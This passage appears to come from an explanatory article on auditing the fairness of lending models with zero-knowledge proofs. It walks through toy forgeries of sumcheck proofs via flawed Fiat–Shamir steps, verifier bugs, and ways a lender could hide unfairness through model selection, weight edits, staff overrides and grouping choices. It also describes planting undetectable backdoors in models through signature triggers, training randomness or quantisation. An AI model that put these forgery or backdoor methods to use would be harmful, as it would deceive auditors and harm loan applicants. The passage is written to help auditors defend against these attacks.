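Range checks like this make proofs slower, and many repeat what other equations already guarantee. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, removed up to 48.7% of the equations from circuits made by the toolkits EZKL and zkml. This cut proving time by a third on average.

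Removing checks by hand is risky. If x + y = 10 and both numbers must lie between 0 and 10, either range check can be removed because it follows from the other and the sum. But if a developer removes both, x could be −90 and y could be 100. Xue and colleagues' tool therefore records which remaining equations justify each removal. Xue and colleagues also warn that circomlib-ml, a commonly cited library of machine-learning circuits, omits checks needed for soundness.

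Such faults are not rare. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) studied 141 vulnerabilities reported in proof systems between 2018 and 2024, and found that the unusual way of programming circuits often leads developers to leave values unconstrained. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a tool that feeds false secret values into proof software to see whether it accepts them. The tool found 13 bugs in four toolchains. Seven affected soundness, and the developers fixed six of those.

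A lender could avoid writing a circuit by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. But these machines can have bugs. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (*Arguzz*, 2025) tested six and found eleven bugs in three of them, including one that earlier audits had missed.

Testing can find a missing equation, but showing that none is missing requires a mathematical proof that the circuit allows only correct results. In a disputed case, a court-appointed expert who is allowed to see the weights can also rerun the model.

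#### Predictable challenges

In the toy sumcheck proof, the applicant chose the random number 5 after the lender had sent its polynomial. When a proof has to convince people who weren't there, the lender's software instead uses the Fiat–Shamir method, which derives the number by hashing the proof so far.

If the developer leaves the polynomial out of the hash, the lender knows the number before it chooses the polynomial. The true score was 18, but the lender can claim 20 by sending 5x² − 29x + 22. Its values at 0 and 1 are 22 and −2, which sum to 20, and its value at the known number, 5, is 2, as the last check requires. Chaliasos and colleagues describe a fault in the Fiat–Shamir step, known as "Frozen Heart", which arose because the original papers described their proof systems incompletely.

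The verifier's software can also omit a comparison. Kim (2026) found such a fault in Jolt, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, and described it in *Breaking Jolt's Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim*. One version of Jolt's verifier accepted an intermediate value without checking that it came from the preceding polynomial. In the toy example, the lender could send the false polynomial x² − 5x + 12, whose value at 5 is 12, then claim the value is 2. Jolt's developers fixed the fault soon after Kim reported it.

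These were programming mistakes, but in 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a correctly programmed Fiat–Shamir step can fail too. The usual security argument treats the hash as a random function whose output the prover can't predict. But a circuit can contain the hash function, compute the upcoming challenge and adjust a false result to fit it.

One attack applies to a popular kind of proof based on GKR, a protocol that applies sumcheck to a circuit one layer at a time. For any circuit, an attacker can construct another that gives the same output on every input but lets the prover claim any output.

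Running a circuit on examples wouldn't show whether it can compute the hash used for the challenges, so the auditor should compile the circuit from public source code and check that it can't. Many audit circuits already contain a hash function to check the commitment, so the challenges should use a different one, preferably one that takes more steps than the circuit can fit. An auditor can avoid the problem by picking the challenges directly, but the resulting proof won't convince anyone else.

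#### Set-ups and security reviews

As with KZG, anyone who keeps the secret from a trusted set-up can forge proofs, and checking a proof cannot reveal the forgery. Some proof systems, such as Groth16, need a separate set-up for each circuit, so the lender would need a new one whenever it changed the model's architecture. The auditor can protect itself by taking part in each set-up and destroying its own share of the secret.

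Security reviews help with other faults, but only in the version they covered. Zkonduit's *EZKL*, the toolkit's home page, states that the security firm Trail of Bits audited version 21.0.0. Trail of Bits' *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025) dates the review to March 2025 and puts the effort at 11 weeks. EZKL's *Security* page still says that nobody has audited the toolkit, probably because the page is older than the review. It also warns that an under-constrained circuit could let a false statement pass.

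Changes made to code after a review can introduce new flaws. In June 2026 Axiom, a company that develops zero-knowledge software, reported a flaw in StarkWare's proof system Stwo, after forging a proof that the unmodified verifiers accepted. An outside firm had audited Stwo, and some of its circuits had machine-checked proofs of correctness, but a later revision of the code introduced the flaw. StarkWare fixed it, and no users' money was at risk because only an authorised prover could have exploited it. In a fairness audit, the lender is the authorised prover, so it could exploit such a flaw.

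Scaramuzza and colleagues include Stwo among the toolkits for their audits and treat the proof software as trusted code. They rely on ordinary precautions against tampered copies, such as signed releases and a list of the software's components.

An auditor can rely less on one program by asking for a second proof from an independently written system. The public record should state which software version produced each proof. If someone finds a flaw, the lender can prove the affected decisions again with corrected software, provided it has kept the old model and inputs.

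### The choice of model

Even with perfect software, the proof reveals nothing about the models the lender rejected. A lender can legitimately choose the model with the smallest approval gap from several equally accurate ones. Researchers recommend this as a way to make decisions fairer, and a fresh sample will show whether the gap is really small. But the chosen model may still cause harm in ways the audit doesn't measure.

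Suppose two models each approve 60% of men and 58% of women. The first approves 58% of women at every age. The second approves 70% of women under 40 and 46% of older women, and the two age groups are the same size. Both models have a gap of 0.02 between men's and women's approval rates, so a lender that prefers younger customers can choose the second and still pass the audit.

Chou and colleagues simulated firms that reversed individual decisions by choosing among similar models. They also tested whether extra standards for ranking, calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual outcomes) and the impact ratio would prevent this. With these standards, the share of German credit applicants whose decision a firm could reverse fell from 48.5% to 35.0%. For home-equity credit, it fell from 12.8% to 9.3%.

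Choosing among models can also shift overall figures. In a study of California wildfires, climate change accounted for 32% of the risk of extreme fire growth under the model chosen in good faith. Among models of nearly equal accuracy, the figure ranged from −11% to 48%. With the extra requirements, it still ranged from 1% to 32%. Chou and colleagues didn't measure how far searching among models could move an approval gap.

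The search plan that Chou and colleagues want firms to register in advance could stay secret. The lender would commit to a list of model types, settings and random seeds, together with a rule for choosing the winner. It would also have to prove that it trained the losing models as planned, since otherwise it could enter deliberately bad ones. These extra proofs would multiply the work, since five of the model types alone took 150 training runs in the study's good-faith search. The auditor could reduce this work by checking a random selection of the losing models.

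None of the rules that Chou and colleagues surveyed requires such a plan. The researchers recommend one mainly for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court, because firms keep changing the models in their daily operations. These firms could instead start from a public general-purpose model, which leaves fewer settings to choose.

#### Editing the weights for one person

A provider can also edit a finished model to change one decision. Suppose two people are about to apply to the toy lender. One has an income of 5 and 3 years in the job, and scores 21. The other has an income of 4 and 4 years in the job, and scores 20. If the lender changes the weight on income from 3 to 2 and the weight on years from 2 to 3, the first applicant's score drops to 19 and the second's stays at 20, so only the first loses the loan.

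With two weights, the lender can control the scores of only two people like these. Chou and colleagues prove that a model with enough adjustable parameters can give one person any score while everyone else on a list keeps theirs. This doesn't hold for people whom the model can't distinguish from the target or from a combination of the others. In tests with tree-based models on four datasets, they could, with one exception, reverse the decision about anyone in the validation data while keeping the prediction error within 1% of the best model's.

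A commitment gives some protection, because the lender can't target a person it doesn't know about when it commits. But it could still target existing customers, who may apply again. A proof of training would expose the edit, because the declared procedure wouldn't have produced the edited weights.

#### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a provider can plant backdoors that no feasible test will find.

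One way to plant a backdoor works with any model. The altered model checks whether certain digits of the input form a valid digital signature on the rest. If they do, it changes its decision, and otherwise it behaves like the original. A lender could sell loan approvals by telling buyers the exact amounts to enter for their income and savings. Without the signing key, an auditor can't find any application that the two models treat differently.

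Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check. For certain simple neural networks, Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor even from people who have the weights and the training data. To plant it, the provider only has to change how the supposedly random numbers used in training are chosen.

Small credit models leave less room for a backdoor triggered by a digital signature hidden in the input. An application with ten answers, each with 100 possible values, can hold about 66 bits of information, while an ordinary digital signature takes several hundred. The auditor can enforce this limit by requiring the committed input processing to round the answers to those values. A simpler trigger, such as one rare combination of answers, would still fit. If one applicant in a million has that combination, a random sample of 10,000 applicants will miss it 99% of the time.

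*Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors that stay dormant in the original model and become active when the model is rounded, or quantised. An auditor who tested only the original would miss the backdoor, which is another reason to test the integer version that the lender uses.

The table shows when a proof of training would help. As Luck and colleagues showed, it offers no protection against forged data.

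| What the lender did | Would a proof of training expose it? | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the finished weights | Yes | Retraining from the original code and data |
| Picked one of many honestly trained models | No | A registered search plan, with proofs for the other candidates |
| Forged the data to suit a known audit set | No | A fresh audit sample |
| Planted a backdoor through the random numbers used in training | Only if the declared procedure takes those numbers from a public source or a joint coin toss | No general test known |
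| Planted a backdoor through the training data | No | No general test known |

### Decisions outside the model

A proof of inference covers the computation from the model's inputs to its output. The lender can influence who gets a loan before or after that computation.

#### Inputs

Applicants can compare their own answers with the public statement, but they can't check a figure that the lender calculates. Suppose the lender calculates a "stability score" from each person's address for the model to use, and the circuit takes the score as an input and does not include the calculation behind it. The lender could give everyone in the audit sample a good score and later give real applicants from some districts a bad one. To prevent this, the circuit has to include the calculation, so that its inputs are facts the applicant can check.

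Scaramuzza and colleagues protect test data by publishing a Merkle root of the approved inputs. Each proof shows that its input is on the approved list, but the list can't include data from people who haven't applied yet.

Accurate inputs can still act as proxies, as an address can for race. An audit of approval rates by race would expose the effect, but the proof can't show whether the lender has a legitimate reason to use the address.

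#### Staff who overrule the model

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the certified model approves 600 of the men and 580 of the women. The gap in approval rates is 0.02, within the tolerance of 0.05. The lender's staff then apply their own rule, refusing anyone who has taken more than six months off work in the past three years. This removes 30 of the approved men and 110 of the approved women. The lender therefore lends to 570 men and 470 women, so the gap in final decisions is 0.10.

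All the proofs remain valid, because the model did approve those 140 people. Each of them has a proof of approval and a letter refusing the loan. If an auditor asked 30 randomly chosen people with approvals whether they got the money, there would be a 98% chance of finding at least one who didn't.

Staff can also produce the same gap by lending to people the model refused. Suppose they keep all the model's approvals and also lend to 80 of the 400 men it refused, but to none of the women it refused. Now 680 men and 580 women get loans, and the gap is again 0.10. The 80 men have no reason to complain.

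To catch both, the auditor has to use accounting or credit bureau records to measure the gap in loans paid out, and compare those loans with the model's decisions. The comparison also shows where the gap comes from. In the first case, staff overruled 5% of the approvals for men and 19% of those for women.

The lender could have included the rule about time off work in its commitment, along with the pass mark. The audit would then have measured a gap of 0.10, and the model would have failed. Case-by-case judgement by staff can't be written as a circuit, so the lender should record each override and its reason, and the auditor should check those records against the payments.

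A rule can also apply before the model runs. Suppose an online form turns away people without a permanent contract, and the 2,000 applicants are only those who got past it. If the form turned away 20 men and 200 women, the lender approved 600 of the 1,020 men who tried to apply and 580 of the 1,200 women, a gap in approval rates of about 0.105. The people turned away never received a decision, so neither the proofs nor the lender's records of decisions include them. Test applicants or a count of the forms people started could reveal the rule.

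#### The measure and the groups

Even after the auditor has settled on group fairness, the lender may be able to choose a measure that suits its results. Suppose it approves 10% of men and 6% of women for a premium credit card. The gap in approval rates is 0.04, which passes with a tolerance of 0.05. But women are 60% as likely as men to be approved, so the model would fail the four-fifths rule.

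Combining groups can also hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose the lender approves 60% of white applicants, 40% of 50 applicants from one minority and 64% of 150 applicants from another. The two minorities together have an approval rate of 58%, only 0.02 below that of white applicants, but the gap for the first minority alone is 0.20.

An audit's result also depends on how it defines a favourable decision. A lender could approve men and women at equal rates but charge women more interest, and a proof about approvals wouldn't show it. The auditor would have to compare the loan terms.

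The public statement shows which measure and groups the lender used, so a careful reader can spot a choice that favors the lender. The auditor can prevent such a choice by setting the measure, groups and tolerance in advance.
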